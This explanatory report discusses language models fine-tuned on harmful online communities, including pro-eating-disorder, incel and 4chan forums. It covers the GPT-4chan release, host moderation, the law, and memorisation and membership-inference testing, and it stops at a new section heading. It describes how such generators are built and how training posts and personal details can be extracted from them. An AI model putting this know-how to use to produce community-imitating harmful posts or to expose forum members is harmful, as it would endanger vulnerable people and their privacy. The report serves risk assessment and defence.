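# Releasing Language Models Trained on Harmful Online Communities: Misuse Risks and Controlled Access

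## What these models are and why researchers build them

A community-tuned language model is one that researchers have trained further on posts from one online community, so that it writes like the members or interprets posts as they do. Some imitate political groups or ordinary discussion boards, and others imitate harmful communities, such as forums for white supremacists, forums for incels (men who call themselves involuntarily celibate and blame women for it) and forums that encourage eating disorders. Researchers build these models to study beliefs that members would be reluctant to report in a survey, and to help moderators recognise posts that outsiders cannot understand. But a model that writes like a member of a harmful community will write harmful posts for anyone who asks, so its makers have to decide whether to share it, with whom and on what terms.

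### Models, weights and adapters

Each project starts from a base model, a general language model such as Meta's Llama 3, which has learned to produce text from a large and mixed collection of writing. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Both kinds of training adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. NTIA's *Glossary*, from the US government's telecommunications agency, counts the weights of fine-tuned models as model weights too. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model without asking permission. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one that anyone can download and that users can modify without restriction.

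Fine-tuning can leave a model's original weights unchanged. According to Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, a common method called LoRA freezes those weights and trains pairs of small matrices. Multiplying a pair together gives the change to add to one of the model's large weight matrices. A matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 holds 16 million numbers, while two matrices of 4,000 by 8 hold 64,000 between them. The file of these changes is called an adapter. In an example from Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation*, the adapter is about 6 megabytes and the full model is about 700. Loading an adapter requires the original model, according to Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format*, but an open-weight base model can be downloaded. The technique is now routine. *RedditPersona* (Ghaffari, Hosio and colleagues, 2026) offers a ready-made framework that collects Reddit posts, sorts users into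 communities in five different ways and trains an adapter for each way.

A community-tuned model can be a generator, which writes new text, or a classifier, which labels existing text, for instance as harmful or harmless. Most of the worry about releasing these models concerns generators.

### Why general tools miss coded language

Pro-eating-disorder communities present eating disorders as a lifestyle rather than an illness. Members find sympathy and company there, along with weight-loss tips and "thinspiration", images and text that glorify extreme thinness. Incel forums are organised around hostility to women, and the white-supremacist forum Stormfront around hostility to other races. 4chan is an anonymous forum with few limits on what people post. GPT-4chan, a model made public in 2022, was trained on text from its politics board, /pol/.

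Much of the talk in these communities is in code, which members use to show that they belong or to hide what they mean. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) describe how social media users keep inventing disguised expressions to get past moderation. General tools can misread coded language badly. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 an incel post in which "roping" meant suicide and "going ER" meant mass murder. The model translated "roping" as forming romantic relationships.

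Newer general models still have trouble when the warning signs are in the wording. In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models 97 questions from an eating-disorder forum, many of them full of the community's jargon. They asked each question alone and then with short invented biographies of the user. High-risk answers were about twice as common when the models saw only the question. When a biography explicitly mentioned an eating disorder, safety scores rose by 10 to 14 points out of 100. The twofold gap can't be attributed to jargon alone, because the biographies also disclosed details such as body-mass index, which had a large effect of its own. The grading also relied on another AI model, which rated risk lower than a clinician did in 18% of judgments and higher in 7%, so the true number of risky answers may be larger.

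Developers commonly filter toxic text out of training data so that the model will not produce it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) found that filtering made a model less able to identify toxic text as well as less able to write it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a series of one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text and added 4chan posts in steps, from none up to 25% of the total. As the share rose, the models steadily improved at detecting toxic language, but what they wrote before any steering also became more toxic. The models trained on 4chan posts did respond better to later attempts to steer them away from toxicity. All of these models were tiny by current standards, so the exact proportions probably do not carry over to large ones. The link between recognising toxic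 text and producing it recurs with every community-tuned model.

It is less clear whether researchers need to train a model at all. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell which comments a given Reddit community values, using 75,000 comments from 15 communities on subjects such as gaming, science and politics. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best classifiers trained on the communities scored 0.74, fine-tuned small language models scored 0.64 to 0.71, and the best model working from a prompt alone scored 0.62. But *Handle with CARE* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no extra training, reproduced communities' reactions far more faithfully when its prompt included information about the community. If prompting keeps improving, researchers will have less reason to fine-tune, at least for communities whose language a commercial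 model will imitate.

### Why anyone wants a generator

Moderation mainly needs classifiers, but the case for generators comes from social science. He, Chu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Community-Cross-Instruct* that surveys are slow, costly and prone to bias. They propose instead a "digital twin", a model fine-tuned to answer as the community would.

A second use is testing moderator messages in simulation, since trying a new kind of message on people with eating disorders could hurt them. *Towards Safer Online Spaces* (Penafiel, Kao and colleagues, 2024) simulated conversations, inserted messages that ranged from an offer of support to a warning about bans, and measured how the tone changed. The study used general models with prompts, and the choice of model strongly affected the results. On the same Twitter topic, with no intervention, the median sentiment score was 0.999 for Claude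 3 Haiku and −0.399 for Llama 3. A simulation with such positive conversations is a poor guide to a real forum, which is a fair argument for wanting a model that imitates the forum more faithfully.

*Density-Guided Response Optimization* (Gerard and Volkova, 2026) targets that faithfulness directly. The method maps a community's posts into a mathematical space where similar texts lie close together, treats the crowded regions as what the community accepts, and trains the model to prefer responses that fall there. Gerard and Volkova applied it to eating-disorder discussions on Twitter, Reddit and dedicated forums. In 64% to 66% of comparisons, AI judges preferred the trained model's responses to those of a model given example posts in its prompt. However, the base model had only 2.8 billion parameters, so the prompted model was a weak baseline.

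### One study, step by step

The clearest worked example is *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment* (Chu, He and colleagues, 2024), a study of diet and body-image communities on Twitter. The final version appeared in 2025 at NAACL, a computational-linguistics conference.

The researchers began with 2.6 million tweets from 557,000 users, posted between October 2022 and March 2023. Their search terms ranged from openly pro-anorexia tags to "ketodiet", "ozempic" and "bodypositivity". To identify communities, they linked users who retweeted one another and used an algorithm to find densely connected clusters. GPT-4 summarised a sample of 200 posts from each of the 20 largest clusters. They then merged clusters with similar themes and dropped irrelevant ones, which left six communities: pro-eating-disorder, keto and diet, weight-loss drugs, body image, healthy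 lifestyle, and anti-eating-disorder (people who attack the pro-eating-disorder scene).

The researchers kept up to 10,000 original tweets from each community, choosing those that a language model trained on Twitter could predict best, as a rough check on quality. The body-image and anti-eating-disorder communities had only about 3,000 each. The researchers paired each tweet, as the response, with an instruction drawn at random from a list of 20, such as "What would you tweet?" They added 52,000 general examples from the public Alpaca dataset so that the model would still follow other instructions, and fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3 for each community. One run took about three hours on four H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips, so a small laboratory or a determined hobbyist could use the method.

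To measure how closely the models imitated their communities, Chu and colleagues had each model write tweets on 27 topics and discarded any that closely matched a real tweet from the training data. For comparison, they used a model without fine-tuning, with 250 of the community's tweets in its prompt. An expert on eating disorders in social media compared 300 pairs of tweets, one from each model, and chose the fine-tuned model's tweet as the better match in 248. Automatic tests mostly gave the same result. A classifier trained to identify which community a tweet came from scored 0.53 out of 1 on the fine-tuned models' tweets and 0.40 on the comparison model's.

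The result of 248 out of 300 is strong, but only one person judged the text, and the competitor was given only the first 20 tokens (roughly, words or pieces of words) of each example tweet. For the weight-loss-drug community, the fine-tuned text was further from the real tweets than the competitor's text on a measure of distance in meaning (1.99 against 0.90).

The evidence on harm is weaker. Two annotators with eating-disorder expertise labelled 360 tweets, some real and some generated. Their agreement on whether a tweet was harmful was 0.453 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They jointly assigned a category of harm to only 41 tweets, across six communities and three sources of text. The researchers conclude that fine-tuned models reproduce a community's mix of harms better than prompted ones. That is plausible, but 41 tweets are too few to establish it.

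Finally, the researchers gave the models an eating disorder screening questionnaire that clinicians use with people. They asked each model every question 50 times and used its most common answer to each.

| Model tuned on | Weight-concern score (0–100) | Weight matters more than most things | At least moderately afraid of gaining 3 pounds | Purging, fasting or excessive exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
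| Pro-eating-disorder | 45.0 | yes | yes | yes |
| Keto and diet | 33.3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Weight-loss drugs | 16.7 | no | no | yes |
| Body image | 15.0 | no | no | no |
| Healthy lifestyle | 13.3 | yes | no | no |
| Anti-eating-disorder | 13.3 | no | no | no |

The order looks sensible, with the pro-eating-disorder model at the top and its critics at the bottom. The numerical scores follow from the published answers, but some of the yes-or-no marks do not. The anti-eating-disorder model's usual answer was that it was "moderately afraid" of gaining weight, which counts as a yes under the study's own rule. The keto and body-image models gave identical answers about purging, fasting and exercise but received opposite marks. Oddly, the keto-and-diet model usually answered that it had never been on a diet. Nobody gave the questionnaire to real members for comparison, so the study shows that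 the models differ in a plausible direction, but not that they can screen a community.

### The problem, and the parts that can be released

Chu and colleagues expected their models to repeat the communities' harmful narratives, because a model that left them out would represent the communities poorly. They also foresaw that someone might use the framework to "extract, amplify, and regenerate harmful information", and said they would share code only on request. Gerard and Volkova similarly say that their method reproduces harmful norms by design and has no built-in step to correct them. Standard safety training would not fix this without making the models less faithful to the communities.

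"Releasing the model" can mean handing over any of several things, and they differ in what they let a recipient do.

| Component | What it contains | What a recipient can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The community's posts, raw or as instruction-response pairs | Study real members' words, sometimes including diagnoses and weights; train any model on them |
| Code | Scripts for collecting posts, training and testing | Repeat the work on this community or another |
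| Weights | The complete fine-tuned model | Run it privately, alter it, generate without limit |
| Adapter | The weight changes alone | The same, after downloading the base model |
| Outputs | Posts the model has written | Check the findings, train a classifier, or repost them |
| Word lists | Coded terms, often with their meanings | Improve a filter, find the community, or learn which terms to avoid |

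Withholding one component does little if people can rebuild it from the others. Anyone with the posts and the code can rebuild the weights of a model like Chu's in an afternoon. The code may mostly add convenience, since the paper already prints the search terms, all 20 instructions and the main training settings. Some classifiers can also be used to write text. Chu and colleagues trained one to identify a tweet's home community, and because it is a fine-tuned Llama 3, it can still generate text.

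## The GPT-4chan release of 2022 and what hosting platforms do now

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, published or linked to nearly every one of these components for a model called GPT-4chan. The model wrote like a user of 4chan's /pol/ board, and Kilcher had already let it post there without telling anyone on the board that a machine was writing. Hugging Face, which hosted the weights, had no policy for such a model and worked out its response over a few days. People still cite the case when they argue about releasing similar models, often without separating Kilcher's publication of the model from his use of it on /pol/.

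### From public dataset to blocked download

Kilcher built GPT-4chan by fine-tuning GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from the open-source group EleutherAI, on a research dataset of 134.5 million /pol/ posts from 2016 to 2019. Anyone could download GPT-J and the dataset. In the model's documentation page, or model card, titled *GPT-4chan*, Kilcher wrote that he trained for one epoch (a single pass through the data) and followed GPT-J's fine-tuning guide. He also predicted that the model would produce racism, sexism, anti-Semitism and other abuse, and strongly recommended against deploying it without strict limits, although he had already deployed it himself.

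He began with one bot on /pol/ and later added nine more. Mellor (2022) reports in the Fortune article *'This breaches every principle of human research ethics'* that the ten bots posted about 30,000 times over two 24-hour periods and accounted for a tenth of all posts on the board. They made 15,000 of those posts in a single day. Users noticed the volume, and some suspected a government agent or a team, while others thought the replies too human for a bot. Empty posts eventually exposed the bots, because the model had learned from users who posted pictures with no text, but the bots could not attach pictures.

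On June 3 Kilcher published a video about the experiment. In his Reddit announcement, *This is the worst AI ever*, he linked to the weights on Hugging Face, the dataset, code for running the model on a server, and a website where anyone could try the model. He did not release the code for the bots. He also withheld his logs of their conversations with 4chan users but invited AI researchers to contact him for them, as Andrey Kurenkov noted in the online AI magazine The Gradient (2022). Kilcher therefore used a simple form of controlled access for the logs but not for the weights.

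Most replies on Reddit were favourable. One person typed "hi" into the demo and got a rant about illegal immigrants and Black Americans, but another typed "The meaning of life" and got advice about finding happiness.

The reaction on Hugging Face was harsher. In *Decision to Post*, on the model's discussion page, KCramer asked why Kilcher had let the model post more than 30,000 times unfiltered. KCramer had tried the demo with four harmless tweets and called three of the results "off the rails". One reply was a single racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into a conspiracy theory about Jews.

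Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but at first left the model up, on the condition that Kilcher warn clearly about its problems and that the page's built-in tool for trying it stay off. Delangue thought that researchers could use the model to study 4chan and that its test results exposed weaknesses in existing benchmarks.

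Other users replied that the weights were more dangerous than the built-in tool, because anyone who had them could generate posts automatically and in bulk, as Kilcher had just done. Hugging Face was already developing a gate, a page that makes people request access or agree to terms before they download, and commenters wanted the weights offline until it was ready. The company's engineers rushed out a first version on June 7. Within days, Hugging Face disabled downloads altogether. People had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times by then, according to The Gradient.

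The block came too late to stop the model from spreading, because a user had already copied the weights to the Internet Archive, a public digital library, and posted the address in KCramer's thread. The archive soon held two versions, one for ordinary processors and one for graphics chips.

Kilcher then opened a thread called *Conditions for availability* to ask what would get the model restored, and offered to accept warnings, registration or other conditions. Hugging Face staff explained that they had weighed open research against the spread of racist and sexist content, and had first tried to work with Kilcher on a solution. When time ran out, they gave more weight to the risk of harm. They later made the block indefinite because they had found no licence or gate that would "ensure others use the model exclusively for research purposes". They also regretted not asking Kilcher to wait when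 he contacted them a few weeks before the release.

As well as blocking GPT-4chan, Hugging Face told Kilcher to remove the checksums (short codes for verifying a copy of the file) and not to link directly to another download. But it let him keep a link to his project website, even if the website explained how to get the model.

### Training, covert posting and release

Kilcher trained the model, let it post in secret, and released the weights. Each of these actions raises its own objections, and a research group can train a model without doing the other two.

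Hardly anyone objected to training the model. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, was among Kilcher's sharpest critics, but she agreed with KCramer that there was nothing wrong with building a 4chan model and testing how it behaved.

Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University took a similar view in a public statement they circulated on June 21. It had 360 signatures by July 5, according to Vee (2022), in *Automated Trolling*. The signatories included the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and two of the researchers who had created the /pol/ dataset, Antonis Papasavva and Savvas Zannettou. Kurenkov also signed, so his article is a critic's account, though he wrote it before the statement appeared. Liang and Reich accepted that someone could reasonably train a model on toxic speech, for instance to detect it. They condemned the deployment, in which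 Kilcher had made tens of thousands of hateful posts and hidden that a bot was writing them. Vee describes the statement as a censure of the release, but it mentions the release only in passing and takes no position on whether the public should be able to download such weights.

The covert posting drew the strongest criticism. Oakden-Rayner called it an experiment on people who had not consented, on a forum with many teenage users, and said that no research ethics board would have approved it. Kilcher was working outside any university, so he did not need a board's approval. He told The Verge that the project was a "prank" and that people on /pol/ expect both bots and foul language. Roman Ring, an engineer at DeepMind, thought the posts might have pushed someone into an extreme worldview, but gave no example.

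These objections would apply even if Kilcher had never shared the model's files, but they do not apply to a university team that keeps its model offline. The bots are still relevant to the release because they showed how much one person with the weights could post on a busy forum. But 4chan is an unusually easy target. Kilcher pointed out that most websites require accounts, which would defeat his way of posting, and that even 4chan eventually blocked him.

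Oakden-Rayner proposed releasing GPT-4chan through the system that medicine uses for sensitive data. Applicants would register, describe their planned research and sign a data use agreement. Oakden-Rayner's examples included MIMIC, a database of hospital records that also requires applicants to pass a course in research ethics. Oakden-Rayner wanted this system to become the template for other models that could do harm.

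Kilcher answered by asking for a concrete harm that GPT-4chan made possible and older public models did not. Some of his supporters thought the project would make people aware of what was already possible. Others worried that critics would silence independent researchers. One Hugging Face user compared the model to a knife, which can hurt people or protect them. Vee asks whether responsibility should stop with Kilcher, since other people had published the base model and the dataset and built the site that hosted the model. The dataset stayed online after the block, so anyone with the skill could have trained the model again.

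The two sides disagreed less about access than their tone suggested. Kilcher was willing to accept registration, but he was wary of terms that would ban every experiment involving people or define misuse by the rules of other websites, because he thought both would rule out legitimate work. Hugging Face rejected gated access because, it said, no gate could ensure research-only use. No medical scheme can ensure that either, so the company was setting a higher standard than Oakden-Rayner's own examples meet. With copies already on the Internet Archive, the decision probably made little difference to misuse, but it did inconvenience researchers. Kilcher said that many had asked him for access to run evaluations. For an unreleased model, a scheme that prevents most but not all misuse could be well worth having.

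### Whether the model was more truthful

The main scientific claim for GPT-4chan was Kilcher's statement in his video that "fine-tuning on 4chan officially, definitively, and measurably leads to a more truthful model". His evidence came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions, many of which test whether a model repeats a popular misconception. He reported that GPT-4chan scored higher on it than both GPT-J and OpenAI's GPT-3.

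The scores do not support that conclusion, though nobody disputed them. As Kurenkov pointed out in The Gradient, all three models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version of the test. The wrong options are things that many people believe, and models trained on a lot of human writing tend to choose them. GPT-4chan scored slightly closer to chance. Suppose that guessing scores 25% and fine-tuning raises a model's score from 20% to 23%. The model may have lost some misconceptions and started to answer more randomly, without learning anything true. Kurenkov expected that fine-tuning GPT-J on random strings would raise the score even more, but he did not test this.

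GPT-4chan also did better when the models had to write their own answers. Here the benchmark counts an answer as truthful if it avoids stating anything false, so a refusal or an irrelevant remark passes, and a model that strays off topic could score well. A version of GPT-3 trained for the purpose graded the answers, and it had probably never graded anything like 4chan posts.

Kilcher later said he had meant to show that the benchmark was flawed. Kurenkov had not seen him present the result that way. However, Mellor reports that Kilcher acknowledged the benchmark's shortcomings, and Vee treats the video as a compelling criticism of the benchmark and a legitimate contribution to AI research. If Vee is right, the contribution was a finding about the benchmark, which Kilcher could have shared by publishing the scores. Other researchers would have needed the weights to check his work, but he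 could have sent them to those who asked.

### How Hugging Face moderates models now

Hugging Face had very few rules to apply in June 2022. Its terms of service, dated May 2021, barred misleading or unlawful content and let the company remove anything that concerned it, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024), a study of how hosting sites handle models. Its first content policy, published in August 2022, gave clear guidelines for comments and discussions, but for models and datasets it offered only a public discussion with no stated principles.

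Hugging Face replaced that policy in June 2023 with one that covers models as well as comments. It restricted many kinds of content, including hate speech, harassment and anything that promotes self-harm or suicide. For other cases, staff would consider where a model came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it. *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) named consent as a core value, covering both what users see and how a model represents people's identities and expressions. Any community-tuned model is hard to reconcile with that value, since researchers rarely ask forum members for permission to imitate them.

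Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, also from 2023, sets out four responses to a model that users have flagged as high-risk:

- make it less visible in trending lists and feeds;
- ask the owner to turn on a gate;
- ask the owner to make it private;
- disable access.

Before any of that happens, a user's report opens a public conversation on the model's page, and the company expects the owner to make a reasonable effort to respond. Owners can also add a "Not For All Audiences" tag, which puts a warning in front of the page. The warning helps people avoid seeing violent or sexual material by accident, but anyone can click through it to get the model.

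The current policy is dated April 10, 2025, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. Clear violations of the policy or the law are "subject to immediate action", in the text ConductAtlas reproduces. Staff can also restrict content that fits none of the listed categories, after assessing it individually. Before uploading content, users must take steps to reduce the risk that people will use it to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas's summary in *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can complain by email.

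A researcher who wants to upload a community-tuned generator still can't be sure how staff will treat it. The 2023 policy restricted content "promoting" hate speech, which could mean a model built to spread hatred or any model that produces hate speech on request. Gorwa and Veale distinguish three grounds on which a host might judge a model: what its maker intended, what people have actually done with it, and what they are likely to do. GPT-4chan does fairly well on intention, because Kilcher's model card described a tool for studying online discussion and detecting toxicity, but it does badly on actual and likely use.

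Hugging Face restricts content that violates a licence, which can give its staff a clearer reason to act. In 2023 the company removed a model that apparently imitated the singing voice of China's leader, Xi Jinping, because the licence of an underlying component prohibited political use. Gorwa and Veale use the case to show a drawback of relying on licences, since many countries would regard such a model as legitimate satire.

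Recent pressure on Hugging Face has mostly concerned sexual deepfakes. In 2025, 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* that users had moved the models there from Civitai, a site for image generators, after it announced a ban. They organised the copying while the models were still on Civitai, much as someone had copied GPT-4chan. In 2026 the European Commission was examining a report that Hugging Face may be giving people access to tools for making non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, according to MLex, a regulatory news service.

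### Newer models trained on 4chan

The new rules have not kept 4chan-trained models off Hugging Face. In early 2025 a user called v2ray released two, with 8 billion and 24 billion parameters. v2ray explained in *GPT4chan Series Release* that nobody had made a serious 4chan model for a long time and that it was fun to get instant replies without visiting the site. The release included full weights, adapters and compressed versions. Most of the training posts came from 2023, and none came from /pol/.

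The maker asked people to use the models only for research and to moderate the output before posting it. This request has little force because v2ray's card for *GPT4chan 24B* lists the open-source MIT licence, which allows almost any use. The words "Research purposes only" appear below the licence in a set of joke terms, under which users also agree to donate their souls.

A user called SicariusSicariiStuff released a second family of models in 2026. AI-Radar, a news site, reports that the smallest, Assistant_Pepe 8B, was trained on an extended dataset derived from 4chan. In the card for *Assistant_Pepe_70B* (2026), SicariusSicariiStuff links the larger model's performance to the same debate about 4chan data and says the 32B version shares the 70B model's training data. The maker lists the intended uses as "Shitposting, General Tasks" and advertises "next to no censorship whatsoever". Featherless,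 a company that runs open models for paying customers, lists the 8B, 70B and 32B versions, so people can use them without downloading them.

| Model | Released | Base model | Licence | Latest record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT4chan 8B | Early 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B | Research use requested | 107 downloads in a month (March 2025) |
| GPT4chan 24B | Early 2025 | Mistral Small 24B | MIT | All 47 GB of files listed (April 2026) |
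| Assistant_Pepe 8B | January 2026 | Nvidia UltraLong 8B, altered to refuse less | Llama 3.1 | Offered by Featherless (2026) |
| Assistant_Pepe 70B | March 2026 | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 | Copy under another user's account (July 2026) |
| Assistant_Pepe 32B | May 2026 | Qwen3 32B | Apache 2.0 | 454 downloads in a month (2026) |

v2ray's file page, *GPT4chan-24B*, is the source for the April 2026 entry. The larger GPT4chan model had 235 downloads in a month in March 2025, when the smaller one had 107. The figure for the 32B model comes from SicariusSicariiStuff's *Assistant_Pepe_32B* (2026). GPT-4chan passed 1,400 in about a week, which suggests that the video and the row created most of the demand for it. All of these numbers are rough, because Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether Hugging Face's monthly figures count separate downloads or automated requests.

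The five models show that a hobbyist can publish a 4chan-trained model without attracting much notice, but not how Hugging Face would treat a new /pol/ generator. Both GPT4chan models leave that board out, and the Assistant_Pepe models are general assistants with a 4chan manner. It is also possible that nobody has ever reported them to the company. A closer successor is Nekochu's *Luminia-8B-v4-Chan*, a fine-tuned Llama 3 that its maker describes as an attempt to replicate GPT-4chan.

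### What the law requires of hosts

Laws on harmful content mostly apply to posts, images and the platforms that carry them. Gorwa and Veale found in 2024 that neither of the European Union's two main laws in this area fully covered sites such as Hugging Face. The strictest duties in the Digital Services Act apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. GitHub, the largest software-hosting site, reported 11 to 12 million, and Hugging Face was probably smaller. Such sites do have some lighter duties, including enforcing their own terms proportionately. The draft AI Act concentrated on developers and users of AI systems and barely considered hosts. That may be changing, as MLex reports that the Commission responded to the deepfake report by pointing to both laws, including AI Act provisions due to take effect on August 2.

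Australia has applied its rules directly to a model host. In November 2025, its online safety regulator, eSafety, announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms after warnings that Australians were using models from the site to create child sexual exploitation material. Account holders must now take steps to minimise the risk that people will misuse their models to make such material or pro-terror material. When Hugging Face learns of a breach, it must enforce the terms. If it doesn't, eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million. eSafety's *LOG 187 Document Set* (2026) describes the duty as applying to users who upload "powerful models", so it is somewhat unclear how far it extends to small ones.

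An Australian standard on the Federal Register of Legislation (2024) also has sections on responding to breaches of terms of use, notifying others of pro-terror material, removing known examples of it and paying for enough safety staff. The sections that apply to a model host depend on how the standard classifies its service.

The effect of the new term in Hugging Face's rules on a community-tuned model depends on the community. A model trained on white-supremacist or incel posts may generate praise for mass killers, so its maker would need to show what they had done to prevent pro-terror output. That is difficult if the research depends on the model reproducing what members write. The term does not apply to a model trained on pro-eating-disorder posts unless the model also produces one of the two listed kinds of material.

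Holding a model's weights could be an offence under British terrorism law. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 covers information "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone preparing an act of terrorism. Gorwa and Veale argue that a language model able to rephrase the gist of a manual such as *The Anarchist Cookbook* would probably meet that standard. This is a legal argument, not a court ruling. If it is right, people who hold a model trained on a forum where members swap attack instructions could be liable, while a model that only produces racist abuse would fall outside the section. The Act allows a defence of reasonable excuse, which since 2019 has expressly included academic research. This defence helps a university team more than a public host, which cannot know why each visitor is downloading the file.

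The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 made it a crime to intentionally encourage or assist serious self-harm. A researcher who shares a pro-eating-disorder model for study does not intend this, but someone who uses the model to push another person towards self-harm could be guilty. The Act also requires services that children are likely to use to keep children away from content that promotes eating disorders. Parliament wrote that duty with readable content in mind, so it is unclear how it applies to a file of weights. The duty is a much closer fit for a public demo that writes pro-anorexia posts for any visitor.

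## Testing what can be extracted from the model

Anyone who gets hold of a community-tuned model can try to extract its training material. Researchers use the word "extraction" in two ways. In privacy research, it means recovering actual posts or personal details, such as a member's phone number or diagnosis. Chu and colleagues used it for drawing harmful information out of social media data, which could mean dieting tips or the coded terms that lead to more tips.

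Tests for memorised personal details can entirely miss know-how the model has learned from the community, and vice versa. A model that repeats someone's phone number has memorised something it did not need, whereas one that repeats a fasting tip, which may appear in different words in hundreds of posts, has learned what the community says, as its makers intended. Such know-how is also hard to find by searching the training data. Of the 10,000 tweets used to train Chu and colleagues' pro-eating-disorder model, 20 mentioned "thinspo" and none mentioned purging or fasting by name, partly because the researchers had removed the hashtags. They still had the model write 1,000 tweets on each of these topics.

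### Why forum posts are easy to memorise

A model has memorised a passage if it can continue the passage word for word after seeing only the beginning. Small training sets make this more likely because developers usually train on them several times. For *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) fine-tuned models on at most 5,000 examples for up to eight epochs. They gave each model 12 to 20 tokens of a training example and checked whether it produced the next 20 exactly. Without countermeasures, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model reproduced 12.2% of the passages, Llama 3 8B 18.0% and Llama 3 70B 25.7%. The data came from public collections of news, questions and instructions, so the rates for forum posts could differ, but Chu and colleagues worked on a similar scale and trained for three epochs.

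Much of the memorisation happened in the first few epochs, often before the models reached their best scores on unseen text. Developers commonly stop training when those scores stop improving, so the model may already have memorised a lot by then.

Memorisation rates are lower with larger datasets and a single epoch. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) trained models for one pass over a million short passages and used a stricter test, in which the model had to produce 50 tokens exactly. Pythia 1.4B memorised 0.015% of general web text but 4.1% of people's conversations with chatbots and 4.6% of emails from the energy company Enron. Forum posts probably resemble the chats and emails more than the web text. By the study's estimates, a model ten times larger memorises about 2.5 to 7 times as many passages.

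Repetition had a strong effect too. Borkar and colleagues compared memorised passages with others that were equally easy for the model to learn but that it had not memorised. The memorised passages generally shared far more wording with the rest of the fine-tuning data. In one group of chat passages, the typical count of shared eight-token strings was about 5,100 for the memorised passages and 105 for the others.

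Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured how repeating personal details in training data affects whether a model reproduces them. They added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to a fine-tuning set of 75,000 examples, repeating each between 1 and 50 times, and trained for three epochs. They then gave each model the text before a detail and had it continue. Llama 3.2 1B produced 16.4% of the details repeated five times, 64.4% of those repeated ten times and 94.7% of those repeated twenty times. Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of about the same size, produced almost none at ten repeats and 61.7% at fifty. A number of repeats that is safe for one model can therefore be unsafe for another, so thresholds from published studies can't be relied on for other models.

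Online communities produce a lot of repeated text. Members sign posts with the same handle, copy one another's slogans and update the same personal statistics week after week. Chu and colleagues left out retweets, the most obvious duplicates. But their quality filter favoured predictable tweets, and Borkar and colleagues found that predictable text is more likely to be memorised.

### Searching for near-copies

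The simplest check before release is to generate thousands of posts and search the training data for close matches. Chu and colleagues used ROUGE-L, with a cut-off of 0.7, to filter for copied tweets. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in two texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In its usual form, the score is twice the length of that series divided by the combined length of the two texts, so identical texts score 1.

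Suppose a member wrote "the doctor in Leeds said my heart rate is low" (ten words) and the model writes "the doctor said my heart rate is too low" (nine words). They share eight words in order, so the score is (2 × 8) ÷ (10 + 9), or 0.84, and the filter flags the output as a copy.

The useful figure for a release decision is the share of outputs that such a filter removes. Testers should also prompt the model with the opening words of each training post, because a request such as "What would you tweet?" turns up only what the model writes readily. They should sample several continuations, since the survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) reports that random sampling consistently reveals more memorised text than choosing the most likely word each time.

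The 0.7 cut-off is a convention, and using it leads to errors in both directions. A newly generated 30-word post that includes a real member's username and home town can score far below 0.7, so testers need a separate exact search for names, handles, places and numbers. Conversely, a short slogan can score above 0.7 even if the model never copied it from a particular post. Testers can correct for this by running the same search on community posts left out of training. If the model's output matches those just as often, the model is probably repeating clichés.

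### Membership inference

Membership inference is an attack that tests whether a particular text was in the training data. The attacker must already have the text, so the attack doesn't reveal its wording, but it can still do harm. For example, someone who has an unsigned diary entry by a person they know could use it to check whether the same words appeared on a pro-anorexia forum.

The basic attack measures how well the model predicts a text, since models usually predict their training data better than other text. But some sentences are easy for any model to predict. Better attacks correct for this by subtracting the score from a second, reference model. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Large Language Models via Self-prompt Calibration* (2023), Fu, Liu and colleagues trained the reference model on text that the target model had generated. They reported that this, together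 with a new way of measuring memorisation, raised the attack's AUC from 0.7 to 0.9. AUC is the chance that the attack ranks a random training text above a random outside text, so guessing would score 0.5.

That result probably overstates the danger for a carefully trained model. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that Fu and colleagues' target models had been trained for ten epochs, which makes almost any such attack work well. With settings chosen to avoid overtraining, Ran and colleagues' attacks scored between 0.72 and 0.78 on Llama 2 with LoRA adapters. These scores are too low to establish whether a particular person posted on a forum, but they are well above chance.

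A good result on this test does not rule out extraction. When Noor and colleagues used three common membership and memorisation scores to predict which planted details a model would reproduce, the best of the three reached only 0.69 on the same scale. Testers should therefore also try to extract text directly.

### Planted test strings

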